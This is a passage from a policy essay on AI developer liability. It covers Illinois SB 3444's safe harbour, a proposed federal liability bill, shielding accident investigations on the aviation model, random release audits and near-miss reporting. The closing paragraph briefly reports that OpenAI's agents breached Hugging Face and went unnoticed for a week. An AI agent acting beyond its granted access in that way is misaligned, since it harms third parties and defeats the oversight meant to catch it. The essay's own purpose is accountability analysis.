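But the protection would also cover companies that deserve blame. A developer that carelessly failed to run an obvious test would be negligent but not reckless. It would have to follow a protocol, but it would write that protocol itself. SB 3444 would also waive both publication requirements when a developer reasonably foresaw no material difference in risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A series of small changes, each judged against the last, could qualify for that exception even as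 the total risk grew, much as NASA's reviews kept accepting growing damage to the shuttle's boosters.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This would give companies a stronger reason to take precautions, but jurors who know the outcome would also judge more of their decisions.

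### When candor creates liability

Companies write most of the evidence about their own decisions, and a frank record can help someone sue them. A lawyer might therefore advise executives to discuss a model's faults by telephone rather than in writing. Illinois reduces the fear of publicity by exempting incident reports from its freedom of information law, but the exemption doesn't stop the attorney general from acting on them.

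A stronger protection would keep all safety records out of court, but it would deprive victims of the evidence they need. American aviation law is a compromise. Lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report in a suit for damages, but they can use much of the factual material that its investigators collected. A similar law for AI accidents could protect investigators' conclusions and what staff told them in confidence, while leaving test results and logs available to courts.

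If a company kept no record of why it released a model that its testers had warned about, a judge could also let the jury assume that the record would have been unfavorable. That would give companies a reason to keep records. Illinois adds some pressure from inside companies by prohibiting retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. It also penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A court applying that exception would have to judge a statement by what the company knew at the time.

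### Lucky releases and near misses

Most investigations start after harm, so they miss reckless releases that turn out well. Random checks would correct this. If an outside body reviewed one release in five, chosen at random, a company that made ten reckless releases would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them reviewed. The reviewers would also see ordinary decisions and learn how often a company overrules its testers without consequences. Yearly audits could serve the same purpose if auditors chose the releases to examine.

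The worst catastrophes might leave no person or institution able to investigate, so people have to learn about such risks from smaller accidents and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues report that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include events in which AI nearly causes harm. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub modeled on successful reporting systems in other fields. An advocate of a federal system says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that, without one, the government usually learns of AI failures from the news.

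People tend to judge near misses as if they were successes, so a reviewer should ask what prevented the harm. If a safeguard worked as the company had planned, the event counts in the company's favor. If the data survived because a customer happened to have a backup, the reviewer should judge the decision as severely as if the data had been lost. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, so its monitoring does not explain why the damage stayed small.
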